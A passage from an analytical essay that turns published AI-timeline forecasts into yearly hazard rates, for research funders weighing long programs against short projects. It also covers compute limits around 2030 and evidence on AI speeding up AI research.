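A funder who believes the rising model but uses a constant 5% rate will value the twenty-year program at 37% of its full worth instead of 16%. Under the unknown-constant model, the correct figure is 44%, so the same shortcut undervalues the program.

Switching to the constant rate that gives the right survival odds at twenty years doesn't solve the problem, because the funder has to compare the twenty-year program with projects of other lengths. Suppose the hazard rate is rising, and the funder must choose between a five-year project worth 1 and the program, worth 4.5, if they mature in time. The project has an expected value of 0.83 and the program 0.70, so the project is the better grant. At a flat 9.3%, the program still comes to 0.70 but the project falls to 0.63, so the funder would wrongly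 choose the program.

The same problem arises in valuing companies. Donmez and Sandy (2026), in *Discounting in Valuation Litigation*, describe a firm that loses $10 million a year on research for five years and then earns $25 million a year for five. They discount the research years at 4%, because the risks are specific to the project, and the sales years at 12%, because sales depend on the market. This values the firm at $6.6 million. At 12% throughout, it appears to be worth nearly 2.3 times as much, mostly because the higher rate shrinks the early losses. A single rate of 15.8% also gives $6.6 million, but it is higher than both rates it replaces, and Donmez and Sandy doubt an expert could defend it in court.

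An equivalent annual rate for AI risk is easier to defend, since it is a true average of the hazard rates up to the maturity date, but it applies only to that date. Donmez and Sandy also report an alternative from corporate finance for risks such as a failed drug trial, which is to weight the expected payments by their probability and leave the discount rate unchanged. For research, this means multiplying each program's value by S(T) for its own maturity date. A funder who also wants to discount for other reasons, such as the return on money held back for later grants, can then apply a separate rate for those.

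## Reading hazard rates from published forecasts

Forecasters rarely publish a hazard rate. They usually give the chance that AI arrives by a certain year, or the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving. Two such figures from the same forecast are enough to calculate the average hazard rate between the two years. A funder can then compare the forecast with the constant and rising models, or take the survival probabilities directly from it.

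### Converting two dates into a hazard rate

Let S1 be the survival probability at the earlier date and S2 the survival probability at the later one. The average hazard rate between them is

h = ln(S1/S2) / (years between the two dates)

The average hazard rate between two dates is ln(S1/S2) divided by the number of years between them, where S1 and S2 are the probabilities that AI has not arrived by the first and second dates. This follows from S(t) = exp(-H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, because ln(S1/S2) is the hazard that accumulates between the dates. A forecast of 20% by 2030 and 40% by 2035 gives survival probabilities of 80% and 60%, so the average hazard rate is ln(0.8/0.6)/5, or 5.8% a year. Dividing the 20-point increase by five years gives 4%, which is the average unconditional probability of arrival in each year.

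Survival, the probability that AI has not yet arrived, is 90% at a forecast's 10th percentile, 50% at its median and 10% at its 90th percentile. An 80% interval normally runs from the 10th percentile to the 90th.

If we assume that the hazard rate is constant between two forecast dates, survival at a date between them is S1 × exp(-h × years since the earlier date). In the example, survival in 2033 is 0.8 × exp(-0.058 × 3), or 67%. This interpolation is fairly safe over five years but much less safe over fifty.

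### Kokotajlo's and Ord's distributions

In his March 2026 essay for Forethought, Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts into US presidential terms. The forecast gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Ord gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within three years, about 20% within five, 50% by 2038 and 90% within a hundred years.

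| Forecaster | Period | Survival at start | Survival at end | Average hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | March 2026 to January 2029 | 100% | 72% | 12% |
| | January 2029 to January 2033 | 72% | 37% | 17% |
| | January 2033 to January 2037 | 37% | 24% | 11% |
| | January 2037 to the end of 2050 | 24% | above 10% | below 7% |
| Ord | Now to year 3 | 100% | 90% | 3.5% |
| | Year 3 to year 5 | 90% | 80% | 5.9% |
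| | Year 5 to year 12 (2038) | 80% | 50% | 6.7% |
| | Year 12 to year 100 | 50% | 10% | 1.8% |

Both hazard rates rise and then fall. As in the earlier examples with an uncertain hazard rate, they can fall even if AI doesn't become harder to build, because a long wait without AI rules out the faster scenarios. The hazard rates fall less steeply than the yearly shares. Between the second and third terms, Kokotajlo's share drops by almost two thirds, but his hazard rate drops by only about a third.

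Small differences between neighbouring periods mean little, because the forecasters round their figures. If Ord's "about 1 in 5" is really 18%, his hazard rate is 4.7% in years three to five and 7.1% in the seven years after. If it is 22%, the rates are 7.2% and 6.4%, so the hazard rate falls instead of rising. In both cases the rate is higher after year three than before it, and it is low later in the century.

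Kokotajlo also published his own forecast in *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. He gave a 9% chance of things going crazy by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance that there would still be no AGI in 2050. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) gives his median at the time as December 2030. These figures imply average annual hazard rates of 9% in 2026, 15% from 2027 to 2030, and 11% from then until 2050, with the same rise and fall.

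The 6% doesn't fit Ord's account, however. Ord puts Kokotajlo's 90th percentile after 2050, which would leave more than 10% of the probability in 2050. Kokotajlo may have been using "AGI" loosely. If 6% is left in 2050, the hazard rate after January 2037 averages about 10% a year instead of less than 7%, and survival at twenty years is 10% instead of 14%.

### Tails that few people have examined

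A twenty-year program matures in the part of the forecast that has usually received the least thought. Ord's table shows the hazard rate dropping from 6.7% to 1.8% in 2038 because its last row averages over 88 years, but his actual curve is smooth. If the hazard rate after 2038 is inversely proportional to t, the number of years since 2026, a rate of 0.76/t fits both his median and his 90th percentile. This rate is 6.3% in year 12, close to the rate just before, then 3.8% in year 20 and 0.8% in year 100. The probability that AI has not arrived by year 20 is then 34%, compared with 43% if the rate is 1.8% throughout the years after 2038. Both figures are consistent with everything Ord has stated, but the smooth decline is more believable.

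A single judgment can determine the tail of a forecast. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project published Eli Lifland's forecast for an automated coder, meaning AI that can do all of an AI company's coding. His model put the 90th percentile at 2062, but he moved it to 2085 to allow for factors outside the model. Given his median of mid-2032, this lowers the average hazard rate after the median from 5.5% to 3.1% a year. The change matters for a research program that matures in the 2040s, but not for a three-year project.

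In the same post, the forecasters write that they would never confidently extrapolate their main trend, the length of coding task that AI can complete, for thirty years. Their model runs into the 2050s and beyond, but they expect it to become less reliable the further it runs. A funder should therefore treat the hazard rate it implies for the 2040s as a rough guess, and check whether the grant decision would stay the same if the tail were twice as heavy.

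### Nesov's forecast from compute

In 2025, Vladimir_Nesov used the growth of training compute to forecast when AGI would arrive. He gave a 10% chance by 2027 and a cumulative 30% chance by about 2030, with compute growing roughly a hundredfold along the way. He expected growth to slow sharply after that, with a further thousandfold increase spread over 2030 to 2045. He gave those years another 50% and left 20% for later.

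Reading "by about 2030" as the end of that year, the three years from 2028 to 2030 have 20 points of probability, or 6.7 points a year. The next fifteen years have 50 points, or 3.3 a year. Someone looking at these shares would conclude that the danger halves after 2030. The hazard rates are

ln(0.9/0.7)/3 = 8.4% a year

ln(0.7/0.2)/15 = 8.4% a year

so a program still running in 2035 faces the same yearly risk as one running in 2029. Nesov's median of about 2034 agrees with this, since a steady 8.4% from the end of 2030 brings survival down to 50% four years later.

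The hazard rate stays level even though compute grows more slowly, because each tenfold increase in compute is more likely to produce AI than the one before. The cumulative hazard per tenfold increase is 0.25 before 2030 and averages 0.42 afterwards, but each increase takes five years instead of three. Nesov's explanation is that the longer period also leaves time for laborious engineering that could help.

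But this result depends on survival reaching 70% at the end of 2030. If it reaches 70% at the start of that year instead, the hazard rate is 12.6% for 2028 and 2029 and then falls to 8.4%. We can't tell from a forecast in round numbers which date is right.

### An expert panel and its definition of AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives much slower forecasts. Its panel, which included AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting tournaments), answered between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The institute defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

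The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

The 2050 median assumes that AGI arrives this century, which the panel gave an 80% chance. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives a 20% chance of arrival by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with an overall median of about 2057. The chance that AGI hasn't arrived after twenty years is 67%, or 58% if we assume it arrives this century. The corrected hazard rates are 1.7% a year until 2039, 2.6% until 2050, 2.7% until 2065 and 2.0% for the rest of the century. These figures combine the panel's median answers to two questions, so they may not match any one expert's view.

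Experts in the same survey also forecast how large AI's impact would be by 2040, which may suit a funder better. On average, they gave a 24% chance that AI would be a "technology of the millennium", like agriculture, and an 11% chance that its impact would be one level higher, like the rise of humans. If either level counts as transformative, the chance that transformative AI has not arrived by 2040 is 65%, compared with about 78% for the panel's version of AGI. The average hazard rate is 3.1% a year instead of 1.8%. Part of the gap may be because the institute reported averages for one question and medians for the other, but the demanding definition of AGI probably matters too.

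There is also some reason to think the panel's forecasts are too slow. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take people up to 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the measurement group METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. The panel could still be right about 2050, but its apparent underestimate of the pace of progress is a reason for funders to be cautious about survival figures near 80%.

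### AI researchers and AI safety leaders

AI researchers as a group gave even later dates, at least in autumn 2023, when AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. According to the AI Futures Project, the median date was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of all occupations. A machine that does every task better could presumably do every job, so the 69-year gap reflects the wording more than the technology. If hazard rates are constant, the two medians correspond to rates of 2.9% and 0.7% a year, and to twenty-year survival of 56% and 86%. The answers also depended on whether respondents had to give a probability for a fixed year or a year for a fixed probability. These results are now three years old, and most of the researchers had probably not thought much about the question.

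People who work on AI risk expect AGI much sooner. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed its attendees, who were leaders and prominent thinkers in that field and in AI safety, and 59 agreed to share their answers. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones, whether or not anyone had adopted it. The median year respondents gave for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. For a 25% chance, which 48 of them also answered, the median was 2030. These medians imply a hazard rate of 7.2% a year until 2030 and 13.5% a year for the next three years. The organisers didn't ask for a later percentile, so the survey doesn't show whether the rate would keep rising after 2033.

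In the same survey, 73% of respondents gave AGI at least an even chance by 2035. That figure is a share of respondents, not the probability of AGI by 2035, and it would have been 100% if every respondent had given exactly 50%. The respondents are also a selected group, since people who expect AGI to take a century have less reason to go into AI safety. On the other hand, several said that including physical jobs had made their dates later.

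### Mixing milestones

The two survival figures in the conversion formula have to come from the same person's answers to the same question. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts was December 2030. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that his median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If a reader takes both medians as dates for "AGI", survival is 50% in both mid-2028 and December 2030, which implies a hazard rate of zero between those dates, and no one believes that.

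According to the AI Futures Project, several newspapers made a similar mistake when they compared the most likely year in an old forecast with the median of a new one and reported the difference as a change of mind. In a skewed distribution, the most likely year can come well before the median. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's most likely year was 2028, but that Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then.

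Adding the medians of two successive waits also gives the wrong median for the total. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gives a 50% chance that less than four years will separate AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs from AI that is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields, with 25% for less than one year and 75% for less than ten. A funder whose median for the first milestone is seven years away might add four and get eleven for the second. If the two waits are independent and have constant hazard rates, there is a 59% chance that the second milestone won't have arrived by year eleven. Its median is about year thirteen, because a wait can run over its median by much more than it can fall short.

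### Conditions in the question

A forecast may also be conditional. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the AI Futures Project clarified that its dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Its members had previously been inconsistent about this, and some had explicitly ignored the possibility of a government slowdown. In the same update, Brendan Halstead gave a 60% chance that an automated coder would arrive by January 2030 and an 80% chance that it would arrive by January 2035.

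A funder who wants an unconditional figure has to estimate the chance of a slowdown. Suppose that chance is 30%, and the probability of survival to January 2035 is 60% with a slowdown and 20% without one. The overall probability of survival is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 60%, or 32%. The slowdown case contributes 18 of those 32 percentage points, but Halstead's forecast includes no estimate for it.

The group's newest forecast, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026), also assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. It forecasts that a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive during 2027, meaning roughly that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. In August, Kokotajlo gave even odds of this happening before 2029, which implies an average hazard rate of about 29% a year. If "likely" means at least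 even odds, the new forecast implies an average rate above 60% a year until the end of 2027.

The change depends heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues warned that their quickly published modelling might contain errors, though they thought these unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. Even so, Kokotajlo's March distribution, with a hazard rate of 12% until 2029, probably no longer describes what he believes. That distribution is for a later milestone, but automated research would bring the milestone closer. If automated AI research is the program's deadline, the newer forecast leaves at most an even chance of getting past 2027 without a slowdown.

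### Ten- and twenty-year survival by forecaster

The ten- and twenty-year periods in the table start on the date of each forecast. "Int." marks a figure interpolated between two stated dates, and "ext." marks one extrapolated beyond the last stated date. Where two methods of estimating a figure give different results, the table shows both. For the 2023 survey, the figures assume a constant hazard rate that fits the median.

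| Forecast | Milestone | Ten years | Twenty years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, March 2026 | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 26% (int.) | 10% or 14% (int.) |
| Ord, March 2026 | Could take over and is doubling the rate of progress | 57% (int.) | 34% or 43% (int.) |
| Nesov, 2025 | AGI | 46% (int.) | 20% |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Automated coder | 37% or 45% (int.) | 22% or 33% (int.) |
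| Halstead, August 2026, no slowdown | Automated coder | below 20% | not given |
| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Could automate over 90% of roles | 33% (ext.) | not given |
| Expert panel, spring 2026 | Outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations | 84% (int.) | 67% (int.) |
| Same panel | Impact at least as great as agriculture's | 74% (int.) | not given |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Outperforms humans at every task | 75% (int.) | 56% (int.) |
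| AI researchers, 2023 | All occupations fully automatable | 93% (int.) | 86% (int.) |

No forecast with usable figures for both ten and twenty years matches the rising model throughout. Ord's 57% at ten years would fall by year twenty to 12% under the rising model, 33% under the constant model and 40% under the unknown-constant model. His own forecast for year twenty is 34% or 43%. Kokotajlo's forecast is also closer to the unknown-constant model, which would give 15%, than to the rising model, which would give less than 1%. Nesov's forecast for the second decade almost exactly matches the constant model. Only the expert panel's forecast, at 67%, falls between the constant model's 71% and the rising model's 53%.

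The forecasters disagree far more about the level of risk. For a twenty-year program to be a better grant than a two-year project, its results must be worth about 1.5 times as much under the expert panel's AGI forecast, 2.2 to 2.7 times as much under Ord's, and six to eight times as much under Kokotajlo's March forecast.

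## Judging whether the yearly chance is rising

Forecasters disagree about whether the hazard rate will rise, fall or hold steady, and waiting to see whether AI arrives won't settle the question soon. Suppose a funder thinks the constant model at 5% a year and the rising model that starts at 2.9% are equally likely. The chance of three years without transformative AI is 86% under the constant model and 90% under the rising one, so three such years would move the odds only from 50:50 to 51:49 in favour of the rising model. After ten years without transformative AI, the odds would be back at 50:50, because the chance of that happening is the same under both models.

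To judge whether the yearly chance is rising, the funder has to look at what drives AI's arrival. If the hazard rate is rising, either developers are moving through the possible levels of effective compute faster each year, or their systems are getting close to something that would count as transformative. If the rate will rise and then fall, growth in money, chips, electricity or research staff should slow before AI can make up the difference. A constant rate fits steady growth through levels that all look equally promising. It also fits the possibility that AI still needs an idea nobody has had, in which case better test scores are weak evidence of when somebody will have it.

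### Progress towards an unknown threshold

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines 37 benchmarks into one score, and the best score has recently risen by about 15 points a year. As with effective compute, a steady rise increases the hazard rate only if each new point is more likely to reach the threshold for AI's arrival than earlier points were. To judge that, a forecaster needs some idea of where the threshold lies.

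Nobody has a good way to judge whether the yearly chance of AI arrival is rising. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord observes that AI keeps going from weak performance to near-perfect scores on one benchmark after another, but that there may be one more layer of ability to master, or ten. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that when researchers notice a new evaluation is within reach of current techniques, they concentrate on it. A fast rise on one test may therefore mostly reflect where they put their effort.

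METR's time horizon looks more like a measure of distance. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, and people know roughly what a month's work is. METR estimated that Anthropic's Mythos model had a horizon of at least 16 hours in spring 2026. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a month of full-time work in spring 2027, a year in summer 2028 and a century in autumn 2030. If it doubles every seven months, it reaches a century in early 2034.

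A forecaster who is sure that some horizon in this range would be enough should therefore expect the hazard rate to climb steeply and AI to arrive by the mid-2030s. Anyone who expects AI in the 2050s must think that the trend will break, or that AI is missing something other than the ability to do long tasks of this kind. Ord cautions that even if the trend continues perfectly, nobody knows which horizon corresponds to AGI.

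### Compute and capability trends

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects estimates of the inputs to AI progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, doubling every seven months. Estimates for algorithmic efficiency range from about threefold to tenfold a year, depending partly on whether researchers count only the first stage of training or everything. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the growth in AI computing capacity since the start of 2022 at a thousandfold. Doubling every seven months would have produced only about two-hundredfold growth by mid-2026, so either growth was faster in the early years or one of the counts is wrong.

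According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The hazard rate at any given level of capability therefore nearly doubled in 2024. The score's growth rate has been roughly steady since then. The best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, or about 16 points a year, close to Epoch's estimate of 14 points a year since September 2024.

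The index also agrees closely with the compute figures. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points. If algorithmic gains count the same way, a rise of 15 points a year corresponds to a tenfold yearly increase in effective compute, close to the 10.7-fold increase that forecasters measured when they revisited the biological anchors model. So a funder shouldn't count the two trends as separate evidence.

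The growth rate of time horizons also changed. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) reported a doubling time of 89 days since 2024, compared with 196 days over the whole series since 2019. METR then corrected its recent values downwards by up to 20%, and other groups later estimated a doubling time of about four months. It is hard to tell whether the pace changed again during 2026, because the best models have reached time horizons of 16 hours, and METR considers measurements above that unreliable with its current tasks.

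Mythos prompted the most careful look at whether progress was speeding up again, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (2026). Todd found that Anthropic's own version of the capabilities index showed about six months of progress in two months, while outsiders who converted the result to Epoch's scale put it on trend. He thought the most plausible explanations were that the result was a fluke or that Anthropic had made an unusually large increase in training compute that it couldn't repeat. (Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests a much bigger model.) He also considered that AI might be learning general planning skills that carry over to longer and longer tasks, or might already be making Anthropic's researchers much faster. A reader disputed the planning explanation, arguing that a junior developer who can finish tasks of several weeks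 can't necessarily guide a project of a million lines of code.

Todd also suggested watching whether Mythos could complete six-hour tasks 80% of the time, as he had projected. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes, about half that length but still about three times the figure for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. At the doubling times above, a tripling takes five to seven months. So Mythos was ahead of trend on the tasks most relevant to AI research, though one model can't establish a new trend.

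### The laboratories' measures of AI research by AI

The best reason to expect another speedup is that AI now does part of the work of improving AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how people first wrote all the code themselves, then pasted in snippets from chatbots, and later used agents that write and edit whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the company also reported that its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers, Mythos did better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models released in 2025. In September, Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made those ratings.

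OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. It later published a longer account of how coding agents had changed its researchers' daily work. Willison (2026) joked that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help train their successors, seemed to be the company's new AGI.

These figures mostly measure activity, and eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much progress. The best score on Epoch's index rose at about the same pace in 2026 as in 2025. Anthropic's staff said that Mythos made them four times as productive, but an earlier METR study had found that software engineers greatly overestimate such gains. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research put the true figure at about 1.6 times. Since progress also needs compute, Todd reckoned that a gain of that size would make overall progress about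 1.2 times as fast.

A speed-up of 1.2 times would raise a hazard rate of 5% a year to 6%. The doubled pace that METR later estimated for Anthropic would raise the same 5% rate to 10% if the other frontier companies keep up. An index of released models would show that change only after a delay, because companies release models months after doing the research.

### Does AI research feed on itself?

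If better AI speeds up research, and the research produces still better AI, progress might accelerate without any further growth in staff or chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this self-sustaining acceleration and derive a condition for it. Three quantities have to multiply to more than 1:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per unit of capability) × (capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency)

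They set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been tripling each year. For the last quantity they use 6.5, the number of points Epoch's index rises with each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The condition then holds if one more index point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

Nobody has measured the middle quantity directly, so the estimate is rough. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when the benefit of AI to engineers was not clearly above zero. If engineers became four times as productive over those 16 points, each point was worth about 9%. If they became 1.6 times as productive, which is Greenblatt's figure, each point was worth only 3%. Their productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

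The estimate is admittedly fragile. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but its source also lists a 2026 estimate of tenfold growth. At tenfold, with no change in the growth of research effort, the return to research doubles and the threshold drops to about 7% a point, so 9% is enough. However, OpenAI's hundredfold rise in coding compute suggests that research effort is now growing faster. If it grows fivefold a year while efficiency still triples, the threshold rises to about 23%. The value of each point is probably also increasing, so an average since early 2025 may be too low for the latest models.

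But AI research can raise the hazard rate without passing this threshold. At 9% a point, every 1% gain in efficiency from other causes eventually produces almost 0.6% more through better AI. That gain produces a smaller one, and so on, for a total of about 2.4%, including the original 1%. At 3% a point, the total is about 1.2%. Algorithmic progress at more than twice its former speed would be a serious matter for someone with a twenty-year program, even if it never turned into an explosion.

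The acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each use half the total compute. If AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. AI might also get much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the result, without improving much at other work. Such a narrow acceleration would shorten the wait for transformative AI only if it improved the abilities AI still lacked to reach that threshold. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) adds that growth can't reach infinity in a finite time unless each round of the feedback loop rapidly shrinks towards taking no time. A long training run or a slow experiment in each round would prevent that, although growth could still be faster than exponential.

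The public dispute is partly about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that it "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. They can both be right, because people use the term differently. METR (2026), a note by two of the paper's authors, explains that some people mean any feedback from AI to its own improvement, while others mean only feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The weaker kind of feedback has clearly begun. As for the stronger kind, the two authors don't find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

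### Limits around 2030

In 2025 Todd argued that the drivers of progress can't keep growing at their current rates much beyond 2030. He expected training runs to cost about $10 billion by 2028, which the largest technology companies could afford. Another tenfold increase would take hundreds of billions of dollars, and the scale-up after that trillions. AI chips were on course to use 4% of American electricity by 2028, so ten times as many would need 40%. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could make about five times as many AI chips by shifting capacity from mobile phones, but making fifty times as many would be very difficult. The research workforce also had to keep doubling every one to three years, because each discovery makes the next one harder.

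He concluded that growth would slow sometime between 2028 and 2032 unless AI had by then become good enough to pay for its own expansion or take over much of the research. He gave the two outcomes roughly even odds, though his figure varied between 30% and 80% depending on the day. He illustrated a slowdown with growth of only 50% a year, at which an advance like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take more than fourteen years instead of two and a half. In the hazard formula, the same change would cut a rate of 10% a year to less than 2%.

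Suppose the rate is 10% a year for the next five years and 2% a year after that. The chance that AI has not arrived is then 55% at ten years and 45% at twenty. The twenty-year program has to be worth only 1.8 times as much as the two-year project, compared with 2.5 times under the constant model and 6 times under the rising one. Most of the risk to the program falls in the first five years. If AI has not arrived by then, the program has a 74% chance of reaching maturity.

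One critic thought the limits would be reached sooner. He counted only raw computing power, because he thought many apparent gains in algorithmic efficiency disappear at larger scales, and estimated that a training system for the 2028 model would cost about $360 billion. Todd's figures, which included those gains, implied about $60 billion. If the critic is right, effective compute has been growing more slowly than usually estimated, and money will run short earlier.

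Evidence since then is mixed. Revenue has grown faster than Todd's argument required. Todd reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Part of this acceleration came from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold, so combined growth would have sped up even if neither company's growth rate had changed.

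The supply of chips looks tighter. At 3.3-fold growth a year, TSMC's fivefold margin would last about sixteen months, or somewhat longer if better chip designs supply part of the growth. The price of renting computing power normally falls by about 30% a year, but it rose 30% in four months in early 2026, evidently because demand exceeded supply. The shortage could come before a slowdown, but high prices also encourage companies to build more. Local opposition has also become an obstacle. Cunningham and colleagues cite a count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 after residents objected.

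Ord expects slowing for related reasons. Some of the early growth came from companies spending more and redirecting existing chip factories towards AI, which they can do only once. New factories take years to build. Human writing is running out as training data, since each year's new books and papers add little to existing writing. He also thinks the recent leaps in mathematics and coding depended on answers a computer can check, whereas a model learning to run a café by the same method would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones.

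Ord adds that if scaling has not produced extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, AGI may need new concepts. A forecaster's estimate of the hazard rate would then fall, as it does in the unknown-constant model, even without a shortage of chips.

Todd's 2026 post on acceleration does not revise the 2030 limits. He wrote that existing trends would probably lead to something like AGI and an intelligence explosion in three to four years, and that an acceleration could shorten this to one or two. Three to four years from spring 2026 is 2029 or 2030, just when he had expected growth to slow. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) describes the same coincidence. With a doubling time of 170 days, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by about 2029. Automation might then start to speed up AI research substantially, but compute growth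 was also expected to begin slowing around that time. If we start from METR's figure for Mythos and use the UK AI Security Institute's estimate of a 4.2-month doubling time for this measure, the date moves to spring 2028. The faster trend makes it more likely that AI reaches the milestone before the limits take hold. A rising hazard rate therefore seems the better assumption for the next few years, but the evidence that the rise will continue through the 2030s is much weaker.

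### Missing ideas

Forecasts based on compute and test scores leave out anything the scores don't measure. In his 2025 debate with Abram Demski, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that a strong mind needs many algorithmic ideas. Evolution found them through an enormous search with constant feedback on each design, he said, and people have found only a few. He distinguished copying an idea from arriving at it independently, as a child does when she works out what a chair is, mostly without help, before learning the word. He thought language models don't learn this way. He considered their performance weak evidence that they were close to AGI, since they did badly on truly new problems, needed far more data than people do, and could do much less with their knowledge than a human who knew as much.

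He accused his opponents of hiding a premise. They saw AI succeed at more and more tasks and concluded that it would soon succeed at truly creative ones, but they didn't say what justified that conclusion.

If he is right, better scores don't show that the hazard rate is rising, but it may still be. The rate would be constant if only one idea were missing and researchers searched for it steadily. Suppose instead that they need three ideas in sequence, each taking ten years to find on average. The hazard rate then rises from zero at the start to about 2% a year in year ten and 4% in year twenty, and a twenty-year research program has a 68% chance of maturing before AI arrives. A constant rate is the best assumption if nobody can tell how many ideas remain.

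Demski gave roughly even odds that AI would be improving itself without limit by 2029. He first argued that successive models had gone from elementary-school writing to graduate-level knowledge in six years, so it would be an odd coincidence if progress stopped near human level. Benson-Tilsen answered that a ceiling near human level would be no coincidence, because models learn from human data. Demski accepted that this defeated the argument as he had stated it.

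Demski's better reply was that AI companies had already twice raised the limit on what their models could do. A model that only imitates text can't exceed what people write. Training on human ratings, which OpenAI introduced with ChatGPT in 2022, moved the limit towards what people can recognise as good. Training on problems with checkable answers, which began with reasoning models in 2024, moved it further. He saw no reason why companies couldn't make more such changes in the next four years. These were new ideas of a sort, and they came less than two years apart, so Demski's examples suggest that useful ideas arrive fairly often. It is harder to say whether they are the deep ideas Benson-Tilsen meant.

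Another participant compared fixing language models' weaknesses one at a time to whack-a-mole, because there would always be more that nobody knew about yet. Demski replied that capability researchers can try again after every failure, and that they only need to build AI good enough at AI research to take over the work. He also addressed the need for data by citing the BabyLM Challenge, in which researchers trained models to about the level of GPT-2 on roughly as much language as a human learner gets.

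At least one of the examples that both sides accepted no longer holds for newer models. Demski said that when he asked a model to prove a new theorem, it produced a plausible argument with a basic error, usually assuming the conclusion. The AI disproof of Erdős's conjecture that impressed Ord went well beyond this by connecting two areas of mathematics that nobody had known to be related. The disproof also weakens Demski's other example, in which models explained category theory well but failed when he asked them to apply it in a slightly unfamiliar way.

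Other parts of the case still hold. Demski had complained that newer models still made errors, which were harder to spot. Ord still expects at least one blatant error per hour of conversation, and more that a non-specialist would miss. He says AI has yet to show the kind of creativity Claude Shannon showed in inventing information theory. So the claim about inventing new concepts remains open, although the examples about solving hard problems look weaker now.

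### What a moving median shows

Forecasts themselves contain some evidence about the shape. Suppose a forecaster gets no news for a year except that AI has not arrived. The median date has to move back, because part of the hazard that led up to it has passed without effect. The forecaster must add the same amount of hazard at the other end, around the median date. The median therefore moves at a speed of

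(hazard rate today) / (hazard rate at the median date)

If the hazard rate is constant, the ratio is 1 and the median arrival date moves a year later every year. The date moves more slowly if the rate is rising and faster if the rate is falling.

| Model | Hazard rate today | Hazard rate at the median date | Median moves back per quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 5% | 5% | 12 months |
| Rising | 2.9% | 9.8% | 3.5 months |
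| Unknown-constant | 5% | 2.5% | 2 years |
| 10% for five years, then 2% | 10% | 2% | 5 years |

Metaculus has two long-running questions to try this on. In the roughly eleven months between August 2025 and July 2026, the median forecast for "weakly general AI" moved back sixteen months, to August 2028. The median for the "first general AI system" moved back only about three months, to October 2032, over eleven or twelve months.

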